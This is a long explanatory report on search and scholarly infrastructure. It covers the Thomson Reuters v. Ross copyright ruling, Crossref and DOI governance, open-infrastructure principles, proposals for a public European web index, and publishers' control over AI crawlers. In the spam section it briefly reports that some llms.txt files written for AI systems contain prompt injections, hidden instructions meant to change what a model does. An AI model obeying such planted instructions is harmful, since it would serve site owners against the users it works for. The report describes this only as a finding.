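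Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the following year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the District of Delaware, largely declined to decide the case without a jury, but he revised that ruling in February 2025. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, leaving open whether any of those copyrights had expired, and he rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

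On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes had a "creative spark", and Ross's use of them was not fair use because the company wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. Ross's executives had hoped that customers would replace Westlaw with their product, and some law firms did.

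Ross argued that nobody can own a sentence from a judicial opinion, and that it should not become private property when an editor excerpts it. Law360 reports that Ross also stressed how little it had used, about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Other legal technology companies supported Ross in a brief. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) argues that copyright cannot cover a single headnote.

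Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, a rule that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. West's instructions to its editors give this criticism some support. Under those instructions, editors should generally follow the court's language and keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, so there may be few good ways to state a given rule.

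The objection is less persuasive for the headnotes in this case. Bibas began with 2,830 headnotes that an expert for Ross had identified as close to the memo questions but significantly different from the opinions. He found infringement only where the question was so similar to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Critics have a better case against extending the ruling to headnotes that mostly repeat a judge's words.

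Ross asked the full appeals court to reconsider, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on December 2, 2026, and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court. The appeals court did not decide whether copyright protects West's Key Number System, which classifies opinions by topic, because Ross had not challenged it in its briefs.

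Ross lacked the editorial work that helps a search engine decide which passage answers a question, and neutral citations would not have supplied it. Ross could already copy millions of opinions, and its users could have cited them by whatever reference the courts accepted. A court can number its decisions and paragraphs with little effort, especially now that word processors do most of the numbering, but preparing headnotes requires someone to read each decision and judge which points matter.

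The ruling forbids copying West's headnotes for a rival product, but anyone can still summarise the opinions. Language models have made such summaries far cheaper to produce than they were when Ross hired LegalEase, so this part of Thomson Reuters' advantage may shrink. A new service would still have to persuade judges and lawyers to trust it, and most of them already use Westlaw.

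## The case for member-run registries: the DOI and Crossref

A court can number its own decisions because it issues all of them. Research papers come from thousands of publishers and constantly cite one another, so no single publisher could number them all. Publishers instead set up a shared registry, an organisation that records an identifier for each document. Its members govern it, so no single company can close it as Microsoft closed the Bing APIs.

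The main example is Crossref, a non-profit that accounts for the vast majority of DOI use and has more than 25,000 members in 167 countries. Crossref's *Persistent identifiers in research infrastructure policy* (2026), published in July to advise governments, makes a strong claim for the model: "Participation never becomes lock-in", because national institutions govern the registry instead of buying a service from it.

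### How a DOI works

A DOI (digital object identifier) has a prefix and a suffix, separated by a slash. In 10.13003/q4vu-l2mw, the DOI of Crossref's July paper, the prefix identifies the organisation that registered the paper, and the suffix is that organisation's own label for it. The prefix stays the same even if a journal changes owner, so it does not reliably show who publishes an article now.

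To register an article, a publisher sends a registration agency such as Crossref the article's DOI, its web address and metadata that describes the article. The metadata can include the authors, funders, licence and references, and any later correction or retraction. The web address goes into the Handle System, a network of databases for looking up identifiers. When a reader clicks on a DOI, the resolver at doi.org looks up the address there and redirects the browser.

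Suppose a small journal moves to a new website. The publisher sends the new addresses to its DOI registration agency, which costs nothing at Crossref, and every saved or printed DOI link then leads to the new site. If the publisher forgets, doi.org keeps sending readers to the old address, where they may find an error message or somebody else's page. The DOI Foundation, which runs the resolver, leaves this upkeep to whoever registered the DOI, according to its page *Who are the members & users?* A reader who reaches a dead page can still look up the title and authors in the agency's record and search for another copy.

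A DOI's durability therefore depends on the publisher keeping its record current. Crossref requires its members to maintain their records, and reports that they have updated close to 70% of the records registered in the past decade. That is good evidence that many publishers look after their records, but the figure includes corrections to authors' names as well as new addresses, so it does not show how many links are broken.

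For an AI assistant, the metadata may be more useful than the link. An assistant that has found an article can use Crossref's free API to check whether the journal has retracted it. It cannot search every DOI this way, because each of the 12 registration agencies keeps its own records. Two agencies can also register different DOIs for the same article. If an assistant does not know which agency registered a DOI, it can request the metadata from the resolver instead of the page, but only if the agency supports such requests.

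### Who governs each layer

The DOI Foundation, a non-profit corporation registered in Delaware in 1997, runs the resolver. Registration agencies belong to the foundation, and publishers and other research organisations belong to the agencies. DataCite, the other large agency for research, initially focused on datasets and now covers more than 30 types of material. The table draws on the foundation's membership terms and its *Board & Governance*, Crossref's current fees, and a March self-assessment by DataCite (2026).

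| | DOI Foundation | Crossref | DataCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Registration agencies and a few supporters | More than 25,000 publishers, universities, funders and others | More than 1,700 research organisations |
| Annual fee | $35,000 for general members, which the board may lower to $11,500; $2,000 for affiliates | $200 to $50,000 depending on size, plus a fee per document; free in some poorer countries | Membership and service fees |
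| Votes | Agencies and general members vote; affiliates do not | One per voting member | Members vote in a general assembly |
| Board | 12 directors, one from each agency | 16 directors, half of them from smaller members | Directors from member organisations |

Only one of the DOI Foundation's 12 directors represents Crossref, although that director is also the treasurer. Other directors represent agencies that register films or construction products, or that serve China, Japan or South Korea. This arrangement stops Crossref from dominating the smaller agencies, but it also gives Crossref's members little say over the resolver that all their DOI links depend on.

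DataCite's members have more direct control than Crossref's because their assembly approves the budget and can amend the statutes. At Crossref, the board sets the fees and a majority of directors can rewrite the rules, according to its *Bylaws*. Members elect the board and can remove a director by a two-thirds vote of those present at a meeting. A quorum is 100 members, so 67 could in principle remove a director at the annual meeting. But forcing the board to call a special meeting takes 40% of all votes, or about 10,000 members.

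### Publishers' weight at Crossref

The most common worry about Crossref, whose legal name is still Publishers International Linking Association, is that large publishers control it. Crossref's *Board & governance* classes five of the 16 organisations on the 2026 board as publishers, including the large commercial publishers Elsevier, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis. The other 11 are three university presses, two universities, two societies, three other non-profits and one research funder. The chair comes from the French ministry of higher education.

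Each voting member has one vote whatever it pays, and the bylaws divide the board equally between smaller and larger members. The bylaws set the dividing line so that the smaller members bring in about half of Crossref's revenue. Until 2025, a publisher counted as small if its annual fee was $1,650 or less. For the 2026 election the limit was $550, according to Crossref's *Express your interest in joining our Board of Directors* (2026). A press with $6 million in annual revenue now competes with Elsevier for a large-member seat, while the eight small-member seats go to organisations with revenue of no more than $5 million.

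Crossref's *Election process and results* shows that Elsevier has nevertheless won a seat every three years from 2004 to 2025. Until 2017 the nominating committee never put forward more candidates than seats. It now does, but it still rules out most applicants before members vote. In 2025, 51 members applied for five seats, and the board told the committee to nominate at most two more candidates than seats in each size group. Three of the committee's five members sit on the board.

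The three big commercial publishers cannot outvote the other 13 directors, so there are stronger objections than publisher control. Geoffrey Bilder, who worked for Crossref and co-wrote the principles it has adopted for open infrastructure, is more concerned about people who have no vote. American tax law treats Crossref as a business league, whose members must share a trade. Bilder (2024) points out in *Crossref updates its POSI self-assessment after 1,005 days* that this excludes organisations that only use the metadata from membership. An AI company could pay Crossref $44,000 a year for a faster data service and have no say in how Crossref runs it.

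Bilder also noticed that when a research funder left the board in 2023, a publisher took its seat. An Austrian funder joined in 2025. Crossref's *March 2026 board meeting summary* (2026) explains that the California Digital Library gave up its seat in February 2026 and that the board appointed Pan Africa Science Journal based on the latest election results. Crossref admits that it does not fully represent the people who rely on it, and in July its board discussed changes to its structure.

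Users of Crossref's metadata need a vote less than customers of Google or Bing do, because Crossref gives the data away. They would have more reason to want one if its terms got worse. Crossref says on *RCFS*, its fee review page, that it will probably raise the price of the faster service.

### Which commitments are enforceable

Bilder's principles are the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI), which nearly 30 organisations have adopted. The current version, by the POSI Adopters (2025), has 20 commitments in three groups. Under the first group, which covers governance, the board should come from the community that uses the service, and the organisation should not lobby to entrench itself. The organisation should also have a "living will", a plan for winding down or for handing its data, services and staff to a suitable successor.

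The second group covers money. Regular income should pay for daily operations, with grants reserved for temporary projects, because an organisation that depends on grants can collapse when one ends. A registry should also keep reserves, and charge for services but not for data.

The third group, called insurance, is meant to let users leave. If the data and software are open and no patent prevents it, a dissatisfied community can "fork" the service by setting up an independent copy. Bilder (2025), in *Comments on Proposed POSI 2.0 Revisions*, calls POSI a "Ulysses Pact", after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so he could not give in to the Sirens. He thinks a hostile buyer would gain little from an infrastructure that its users could copy.

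POSI is only partly binding, because no organisation oversees it and its adopters assess themselves. Crossref's *POSI 2.0 feedback* (2025) describes the principles as "not rules or a checklist". Crossref let 1,005 days pass between two of its assessments, and Bilder complained that the second did not mention the funder's departure. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications, admits in *Foundations of Trust* that it had not updated its living will for five years.

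Some of Crossref's commitments have legal force. Its bylaws guarantee elections and equal votes, although the board could amend them. Its open licences are harder to undo, because anyone who has downloaded the metadata can keep using that copy whatever Crossref later decides. Its reserve equals a year's expenses, but a future board could spend it. The bylaws do not mention POSI or a successor organisation, so the living will is only a promise. DataCite's statutes set out what happens if it dissolves, but its pledge that any successor would follow POSI appears only in its self-assessment.

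The right to copy Crossref is also incomplete. According to its *2024 POSI audit* (2024), Crossref had not yet met two of the principles, open-source software and governance by its stakeholders. In July 2026 it set aside $4.9 million to rebuild a system more than 20 years old, in which a change to one part can break another. DataCite offers a more complete right to copy, since it publishes its software under an open licence and has waived its rights in the data.

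Users can copy Crossref's metadata much more easily than they can replace the resolver, because even a copy of Crossref with all its software could not take over the existing links. Bilder accepts that a fork leaves behind domain names, trademarks and private data, but points out that programmers have still copied large projects, such as the office software OpenOffice, which became LibreOffice. The comparison is weaker for identifiers, because people who prefer LibreOffice can install it, whereas billions of DOI links would still go through doi.org, and the DOI Foundation would have to agree to send them to the new registry's records. In 2024 Bilder counted three organisations that Crossref depended on and that had not adopted POSI. He also noted that the Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual standard for open-source licences, had not approved the Handle System's licence.

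### Microsoft Academic and OpenAlex

Microsoft has closed an index that researchers relied on. Its free search engine for research papers, Microsoft Academic, used a dataset of papers, authors and citations called the Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft built largely from pages that Bing had crawled. Other companies and universities built tools on the dataset. In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would shut down the search engine and the dataset at the end of the year, and users could do nothing to stop it.

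But because Microsoft had released the data under an open licence, OurResearch, a small American non-profit, could use the last version to launch a free replacement, OpenAlex, in January 2022. Bing's customers had no openly licensed copy to turn to in 2025.

OpenAlex is good evidence for open data, but much weaker evidence for the rest of POSI. Microsoft Academic had no elected board or living will, yet its data survived. OurResearch did not get the crawler or software, though, and a list of papers soon goes out of date. It had to write its own software and find new papers through other sources, above all Crossref. The rescue depended on a registry to which publishers were already reporting their new articles.

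OpenAlex has adopted POSI itself. In *Recommitting to the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI)*, OpenAlex gives itself full marks for open data and software but only partial marks for its living will and reserves. An earlier assessment by OurResearch rated the living will complete. The newer rating may reflect a stricter standard, since the 2025 version of POSI calls for defined criteria for a successor. If OpenAlex ran out of money, its users would again have the data, and this time the software too, but they would still need to find someone to run it.

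### Fees and uneven coverage

Crossref charges an annual fee, plus $1 to register a recent article and 15 cents for an older one. A volunteer-run journal that spends less than $1,000 a year and publishes 20 articles pays a $200 annual fee and $20 for registration, or $11 an article. A publisher with more than $500 million in revenue and 100,000 articles pays a $50,000 annual fee and $100,000 for registration, or $1.50 an article. The small journal's annual fee is much lower, but it pays more per article because it spreads that fee over far fewer articles.

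Crossref has responded by waiving all these fees in some poorer countries. At the end of 2025, the scheme had 628 members with about 334,000 works between them, according to *The GEM program year three and program expansion for 2026*. That is about 0.2% of Crossref's 185 million records. The share should grow, because Crossref extended the waiver to 18 more countries in January 2026, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. But a journal still needs someone to prepare the metadata, and an AI system that limited its search to works with DOIs would miss the journals that have nobody to do it.

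Archives will gain more from another change. From January 2027, Crossref will charge nothing to register works published more than two full years earlier (*Fee update*, 2026). A national library with 200,000 old articles to register would save $30,000. The price for new articles will fall by only five cents, and members told Crossref that this would make no difference to them.

Politics also affects coverage, because Crossref is a New York corporation and has to obey American sanctions. In 2023 its board voted to revoke the membership of organisations in places or industries under sanctions, and in 2024 it created a non-voting class for organisations that can legally join but not vote. An organisation can therefore lose its vote or its membership for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In March 2026 the board approved a sister association in Belgium to make Crossref less dependent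 on one country's laws. The association would give Crossref somewhere to operate from in a crisis, but would itself have to follow European sanctions.

Some gatekeeping protects readers. Crossref can expel members for fraudulent metadata, and in 2019 its board authorised expelling the publisher OMICS. Expelled members can ask the board for a review, a form of appeal that Microsoft did not offer most of its Bing customers.

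### ARK, an identifier without a central registry

Libraries, archives and museums often use the Archival Resource Key (ARK) instead of a DOI. An organisation gets a number once, for free, and can then name as many objects as it likes without registering each one. In the invented identifier ark:99999/map27, 99999 is the organisation's number and map27 is its name for a map. The organisation can run its own resolver or use a shared one that forwards requests to the right organisation.

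ARKs are cheaper for large collections and avoid a single point of failure. On March 17, 2026, an outage interrupted Crossref's DOI resolution and prevented members from depositing records. If one library's resolver failed, only that library's ARKs would stop working.

An ARK guarantees less than a DOI. Its owner does not have to supply metadata to a shared database, and no agency can expel an owner that neglects its links. A library with a million scanned maps may reasonably accept this. A journal has more to gain from Crossref, which matches references across publishers and tells readers about retractions.

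Crossref calls the different identifiers complementary, but its advice to governments favours its own model. *PIDs in research infrastructure policy* (2026), its web page accompanying the July paper, recommends building on existing community-governed infrastructure and evaluating an organisation's financial resilience. Crossref would pass both tests more easily than a new national registry. POSI forbids organisations to lobby for rules that entrench their own position, but allows them to advocate for their community. The July paper's British example is more neutral. The funder UKRI specifies the metadata it wants and lets publishers choose how to provide it.

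### Would the model work for web search?

A registry costs far less to run than an index like Google's, which cost billions of dollars. Crossref expects its fee cuts to cost about $760,000 in 2027, or around 5% of its revenue, which implies annual revenue of roughly $15 million. That comes to about eight cents a year for each of its 185 million records.

Crossref can be so cheap because publishers do most of the work. They describe their own articles, send in about 37,000 records a day, and report changes. Crossref therefore does not need to store the full text of articles or keep checking millions of pages for changes. A web index must do both because most site owners send it no information.

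An even bigger difference is that an index has to rank its sources. A DOI has one correct destination, so Elsevier and Springer Nature don't compete over where it leads. A question about a leaking boiler has thousands of possible sources, and each website's owner wants to come first. If the owners governed the index together, they would be voting on rules that decided their own traffic. One vote per website would also be easy to abuse, because one company can set up a thousand websites. Crossref has less of this problem because it vets applicants and charges most of them to join, and because extra votes would not move anyone's articles up a list.

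Self-description would fail on the open web for a similar reason. Crossref can rely on what publishers report because most have no motive to lie about an article's title, and it can expel any that lie. A website selling fake medicine has a strong motive to describe its pages as reliable health advice, and if it is expelled, it can return under a new name the next day.

A member-run body could still take over part of the work. Microsoft's scheme, in which websites report their own changes, resembles what publishers do at Crossref. If websites ran such a service together and gave the reports to every index on the same terms, a small search company would waste less effort on pages that had not changed. The company would still have to fetch, store and rank the rest, which would cost far more than membership fees on Crossref's scale could cover.

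## The case for a publicly funded or open web index

Membership fees could not pay for a web index, but taxes might. Supporters of a public index want the EU to fund web data the way it already funds Galileo, its satellite navigation system.

Unlike a private owner, a public funder does not have to charge customers enough to recover the cost of building an index, so it can share the index for little more than the cost of copying it. If an index costs F a year to run and c to supply to one company, ten companies spend 10F on separate indexes or F + 10c on a shared one. *Boosting digital sovereignty and competitiveness through a European Web Data Infrastructure* (2025), a policy paper from the Open Web Search Initiative, estimates F at about €200 million if the operator has to buy its own computing. At that price, ten separate indexes would cost about €2 billion a year.

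### One index, many rankings

Companies that shared an index would still compete on ranking and answers. For a question about back pain, one assistant could put official medical guidance first and another could put recent research first, although both searched the same pages. Granitzer and colleagues (2023) proposed this arrangement in *Impact and Development of an Open Web Index for Open Web Search*. They argued that websites now tailor their pages to a few gatekeepers, sometimes at the expense of quality. If many search engines ranked pages differently, websites would have little reason to tailor their pages to any one of them.

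A common index would also reduce duplicate crawling. In *The Case for a Neutral Web Index*, Cooper (2026) cites a finding from Wikipedia's operators that bots cause 65% of their most expensive traffic. Cooper proposes that websites register with one neutral index on terms they choose. Most bots would then use the index instead of visiting each site. Because this index would be a monopoly, Cooper wants regulators to oversee its access, pricing and performance.

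The owner of an index decides which pages it contains, so separating the index from ranking does not make it neutral. Even dividing text into searchable terms involves a choice. The Open Web Index applies one preset rule for this, and a search engine using a different rule would have to rebuild the index from the page text.

Some advocates also have a commercial interest. Kagi, which sells ad-free search by subscription, suggested in January 2026 that governments should fund a basic search service as they fund public libraries. This goes further than a common index, because a public search service would also have to rank pages. Kagi calls such a service a long-term possibility, and for now it demands access to Google's index on fair terms. That access would directly help its business, because it could not get acceptable licences from Google or Microsoft and buys search results from intermediaries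 instead.

### Three attempts

Of three projects, the EU-funded Open Web Index comes closest to the proposal. Fourteen organisations in seven countries, including the University of Passau and the physics laboratory CERN, built a pilot between September 2022 and February 2026. Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, publishes copies of web pages for anyone to use. The German search engine Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant set up a private company, European Search Perspective, in 2024. Ecosia's chief executive told the broadcaster DW that Europeans needed to make sure "nobody can blackmail us".

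The table draws on Granitzer's *Building an Open Index of the Web on HPC Infrastructure* (2026), an August announcement by OpenWebSearch.eu, Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), Ecosia's *EUSP search results are now live in Germany*, and a company profile by portalZINE.

| | Open Web Index | Common Crawl | Ecosia and Qwant's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10.7 billion documents | 2.2 billion pages in the latest crawl; over 300 billion since 2008 | No figure in Ecosia's announcement |
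| Freshness | New files daily, but not of every page | Roughly monthly | No figure in Ecosia's announcement |
| Funding | €8.5 million from the EU for the pilot; no secure long-term funding | Non-profit | Private, with money from Ecosia and staff from Qwant |
| Licence | Research and personal, non-commercial use | Free for anyone | Developers can buy search results |
| Governance | The non-profit Open Search Foundation coordinates; Passau leads the technical work | Non-profit foundation | Ecosia and Qwant own half each |
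| Users | 424 registered in May 2026 | Researchers and AI developers | People searching on Ecosia and Qwant; developers |

Although large for a research project, the Open Web Index is much smaller than commercial search indexes. Google had about 400 billion documents in its index in 2020, according to testimony in the American antitrust case. Granitzer, who coordinated the European project, estimates that the Open Web Index would need to grow 20-fold to match commercial indexes. That would give it about 214 billion documents, roughly half of Google's 2020 total. The project had aimed to cover half the text on the web, which is about five petabytes according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *FAQs*. By April 2026 it had crawled about 1.4 petabytes.

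Ecosia and Qwant have a much smaller goal and far more users. They began serving French searches from their own index in August 2025, aiming to cover 30% of Ecosia's French queries by the end of that year. Ecosia says the index now handles most of its French traffic, and it expects the same in Germany by the end of 2026. Their venture also sells results to developers through a service called staan. *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (Ten Houten, 2026) describes the index as still far from complete.

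Public bodies can support such an index by using it. On June 4, 2026, the European Parliament made Qwant the default search engine on its computers, as Gangwar reports in *Google Search just lost a key market to a rival* (2026). Staff can switch back to Google, so Qwant has to keep them satisfied, which a grant would not require.

### Why a crawl archive is not a search index

A new search engine would need much more than Common Crawl's archive. The November release contains the raw pages, extracts of their text and data about them, and a list of their addresses. Archivarix's *Common Crawl* explains that someone who supplies a web address can find out when Common Crawl captured the page and where the copy is. But a person with a question is usually looking for a page whose address they don't know.

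To make the archive searchable, a program has to extract the words from each page and build an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word. In Granitzer's example, "climate" appears in documents 1 and 7, and "policy" in documents 2 and 7. For the query "climate policy", the program compares the two lists and finds document 7, which appears in both. Without the lists, it would have to read every page for every query.

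The Open Web Index provides these lists, along with page text and data such as language and topic. Only 119 million documents, about 1% of the total, have the vectors needed to match texts by meaning. A developer who downloads the files must still write ranking software, add new pages, remove dead ones and run servers to answer queries. In August 2026, OpenWebSearch.eu was still preparing its first search API, and the index did not operate around the clock. Ecosia and Qwant already offer a search service, but their customers receive results rather than a copy of the index.

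Open data is most useful to those who can afford the work needed to use it. *Open, to What End?* (Neophytou and Mitra, 2026) argues that advocates pay too much attention to what is open and too little to who can use it. Common Crawl supports this argument, because large AI companies have used its archive extensively to train models. The European project has tried to help smaller users by making its data available through the LUMI AI Factory, which offers the computing power and technical support they need to work with it.

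### Cost, freshness and missing clicks

The pilot received about €2.4 million a year from the EU. The Open Web Search Initiative estimates that a full-scale version would cost about €50 million a year if it used Europe's existing public supercomputing centres, and €200 million if it did not. Only part of the €150 million difference is a saving, because the index would take up the centres' storage and computing time, which other researchers could have used.

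Even €200 million may be too low. Kagi estimates that Microsoft spent about $100 billion on Bing over 20 years, although that would cover a whole search engine, and Kagi has an interest in making Google's lead look insurmountable. A study commissioned by the European project forecast a net benefit of €4.5 billion over ten years, but much of that depends on companies building products with the index, which its licence does not yet allow.

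The crawler's speed is another constraint. It can fetch about 100 million pages a day, so it would need 120 days to revisit the 12 billion different pages it has found, and about 11 years to fetch as many pages as Google's index held in 2020. It can visit news sites more often, but only by visiting other pages less often. Common Crawl releases its pages in batches. It collected its November batch between November 6 and 19 and released it on November 23, when the pages were between four and 17 days old. That is recent enough for many research projects but not for questions about the day's news.

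More computers and better information about which pages have changed would help. Cooper suggests that websites could notify the neutral index when their pages change, as some already report changes through the scheme Microsoft helped organise. The Open Web Index's developers have also considered accepting pages that other organisations crawl.

They do not use clicks, partly for privacy reasons, and have considered using simulated searches instead. The EU's order against Google is unlikely to fill this gap, because a public index without its own search engine would not qualify for the click data. Ecosia and Qwant are better placed because they run search engines, though they had not yet benefited by late November. Public money for crawling would also not supply the other things that, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Considerations for Effective Search Competition Remedies* (2024),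 a search engine needs besides an index: ranking software, user data, revenue and a way to reach users.

A free public index could also hurt Brave, Exa and the Ecosia–Qwant venture, just as cheap access to Google's results would. A public owner could reduce the damage by charging large commercial users or by buying data from these companies, but either choice would make the index less of a free common resource.

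### Spam

Spammers can see what an open index contains and which quality scores it assigns, and they have cheap tools for producing text. OpenWebSearch.eu cites a Pew Research Center study from August 2026, which found that AI had written or processed 10% of English-language web content and 35% of the content on websites published after 2022. Much of that text may be useful, but a crawler that fetches all of it will have less time for other pages.

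Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files that websites had written for AI systems. It reported that a few contained prompt injections, which are hidden or misleading instructions meant to change what a model does.

The European project adds quality signals to its data and lets each search engine decide how to use them. Granitzer hopes that a variety of search engines will make it less rewarding to optimise a page for one company's top results. That variety should help against tricks aimed at a particular ranking formula, but it would do less about mass-produced pages, which would use up crawling time and reach every search engine that relied on the index.

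### Copies of other people's pages

Sharing an index in bulk creates legal risks that selling search results mostly avoids. The Open Web Index distributes the text of pages, which may include copyrighted work, personal information or illegal material. The US order against Google avoids much of this risk by leaving page text out of the data Google must share.

OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* (2024) puts most of the risk on users. They must get any permission they need from copyright owners and cover the project's costs if their use leads to a claim. The Open Web Search Initiative wants EU law to provide a copyright exception for the index, protection from liability for what the pages contain, and a clear legal basis for handling personal data. Until those changes are made, the index will remain closed to commercial use, so a start-up could experiment with it but not launch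 a product.

Common Crawl has been less restrictive and now faces a legal threat. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents large American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying their protected articles and delete those it already had. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group also doubted whether Common Crawl was honouring earlier requests. Common Crawl keeps a public register of publishers that have opted out, but this does not remove their articles from copies that other people have downloaded.

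*A Legal Framework for the Development and Operation of an Open Web Search Index* (Wendland, 2026) proposes passing each removal on to everyone who holds the data, using different licences for different uses, and conducting regular audits. A simpler solution would be to keep the page text on the operator's computers and supply only search results. That would make removals easier to enforce, but users could no longer take the index elsewhere if its owner treated them badly.

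### Who could influence a public index

Governments already have some power over private indexes. Ecosia points to American export restrictions on Anthropic's AI in 2026 as a warning that Europe could lose access to foreign technology overnight. According to Irish Tech News' *European Initiative Offers to Establish Sovereign National Search Indices Across the EU*, European Search Perspective claims that losing the main search indexes could make economies collapse within days. The company is offering to build replacements, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

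European Search Perspective's proposal also illustrates the risk of too much state control. IT Edge News' *European Search Perspective calls for national search indices* reports that each country would have its own index and a national ranking algorithm "aligned with local legal and democratic norms". A government could use such a standard to demote its critics as well as fraud. The Open Web Index is safer in this respect because it leaves ranking to others. A government that wanted to hide a page would have to get it removed from the index, and an outsider could detect the removal by comparing copies from different dates. But if most search engines relied on that index, one removal would affect them all.

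The European project spreads its work across data centres in several countries and publishes its software. The Open Web Search Initiative also promises outside audits of the index's neutrality and reports on which websites it includes. These measures would make it harder to interfere with the index unnoticed, although the audits are still only planned.

The current licence weakens the protection that copies provide. The University of Passau, acting for the project, can end anyone's access at any time, for any reason and without notice. The user must then destroy every copy and confirm this within seven days. Users therefore have no right to rescue the index as OurResearch rescued Microsoft Academic's data, and the licence falls well short of POSI's standard. The terms are understandable for a pilot with unresolved copyright problems, but a permanent public index would need narrower grounds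 for ending access.

### Removals, priorities and appeals

A public owner would have to decide what to crawl first. English accounts for 38.9% of the Open Web Index and German for 7.2%. If the owner followed demand, it would spend most of its capacity on widely spoken languages that commercial indexes already cover well. It could instead prioritize the websites of Estonian councils or small medical charities, but then the index would be less useful to a general search engine. The choice depends partly on whether taxpayers are funding a substitute for Google or an index of what Google misses.

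Removals raise harder questions. Suppose a man asks the index's owner to delete an old news article about his bankruptcy, but the newspaper wants it to stay. One country's law favours him, while another's favours the newspaper. The owner has to choose between removing the article everywhere and keeping different versions for different countries. It must also decide whether to hide the article only from searches for his name. A search engine can do this, but the owner cannot guarantee it in downloaded copies of the index.

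The existing plans say little about who would hear an appeal. Under the licence, disputes go to courts in Munich, but it covers the people who use the index, not the newspaper or the man in the article. The Open Web Search Initiative promises clear removal procedures but doesn't name a body to review decisions. Wendland recommends a steward that would act in the public interest, but if that steward ran the index, it should not also judge complaints against itself.

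An appeals body would need to be independent of both the operator and the operator's government funder. It should hear from people whose pages have disappeared as well as from those who want pages removed. Otherwise, nearly all the pressure on the operator would be to delete pages. The body could not review complaints about billions of pages the crawler has not reached. For those, auditors could publish how much of each language and type of website the index covers, and the operator could answer for its priorities when its budget came up for renewal.

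## The case for giving publishers control over inclusion

Under every arrangement described so far, someone other than the author decides whether an index includes a page. Many publishers want to make that decision themselves, whether the index belongs to Google, a rival or the public.

### Permission to index and permission to answer

Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages because search results send them readers, who see advertisements or subscribe. The News/Media Alliance argues that Google, Microsoft and Brave go beyond this permission when they sell indexed text to AI developers. An AI assistant can answer from that text, so fewer people visit the site it came from.

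The alliance cites an estimate that AI answer engines send news sites 91% fewer visitors than traditional search engines do. It also compares the number of pages a company crawls with the number of visitors it sends. Google used to crawl two pages for each visitor it sent, but by mid-2025 it crawled 18. In six months OpenAI's figure rose from 250 to 1,500 and Anthropic's from 6,000 to 60,000. These ratios probably include pages fetched for training, which sends no visitors to websites, so they are a less reliable measure of search than they seem.

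Google's own AI summaries have a similar effect. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet iThome, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when Google showed a summary and 15% when it did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

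Blocking an AI company's crawlers can also fail to keep articles from that company, because it can buy passages from a search engine. Suppose a newspaper blocks all of Anthropic's crawlers but admits Google's. Brave's crawler does not identify itself, and Brave stays away from a site only if the site blocks Google or all search engines. Brave can therefore index the newspaper and sell passages to Anthropic, and Claude can cite articles that the newspaper tried to keep from it. According to the News/Media Alliance, Brave's extra snippets for AI developers can run to 260 words, most of a short news story.

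News Corp sent Brave a letter demanding that it stop selling passages from its index. Brave sued News Corp for a declaration that it had not infringed copyright, then dropped the case in June 2025, so no court ruled on whether an index owner may sell passages in this way.

Some publishers have formally agreed to resale. To appear in Bing's news search, they had to accept a contract that let Microsoft distribute up to 250 words of each article to other companies. The alliance considers such terms take-it-or-leave-it. It wants index owners to disclose who their customers are, how much text those customers receive and whether publishers' refusals apply to them too.

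The complaint about resale is weaker than the complaint about lost readers. Google has long supplied results to other search engines, such as Yahoo Japan, and those results still link to the publisher. An assistant that people use instead of visiting the publisher's site does the same harm whether its maker owns the index or buys results from another company. A rule aimed only at resale would still let Google build such an assistant on its own index.

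### Why publishers cannot simply block Google

A website's robots.txt file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. A publisher can use it to allow Googlebot, Google's main crawler, to fetch the news pages and not the archive. But the file has no standard way to allow a crawler for one purpose and refuse it for another. Compliance is also voluntary, so a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages unless the site blocks it by other means.

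Separate crawlers for training and search, such as Anthropic's, partly solve the first problem. But Google uses Googlebot for both ordinary results and AI answers, so a site that blocks it loses both. Google's other controls each cover a different part of the problem. The table is based on Google's crawler documentation, Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* and PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

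| Control | What it withholds | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Pages from all new crawling by Googlebot | The site loses search traffic |
| Noindex, an instruction on a page | The page from Google Search | The page disappears from results |
| Nosnippet, another page instruction | Text from AI Overviews | The result loses its preview text |
| Google-Extended, a name listed in robots.txt | Pages from training future Gemini models and from grounding answers in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service | None, but AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use the page |
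| The Search Console setting, introduced in 2026 | Pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's personalised feed | None, according to Google |

When publishers block Google-Extended, Google limits what some of its products do with its copies of their pages. Googlebot still fetches those pages, because Google-Extended is not a separate crawler.

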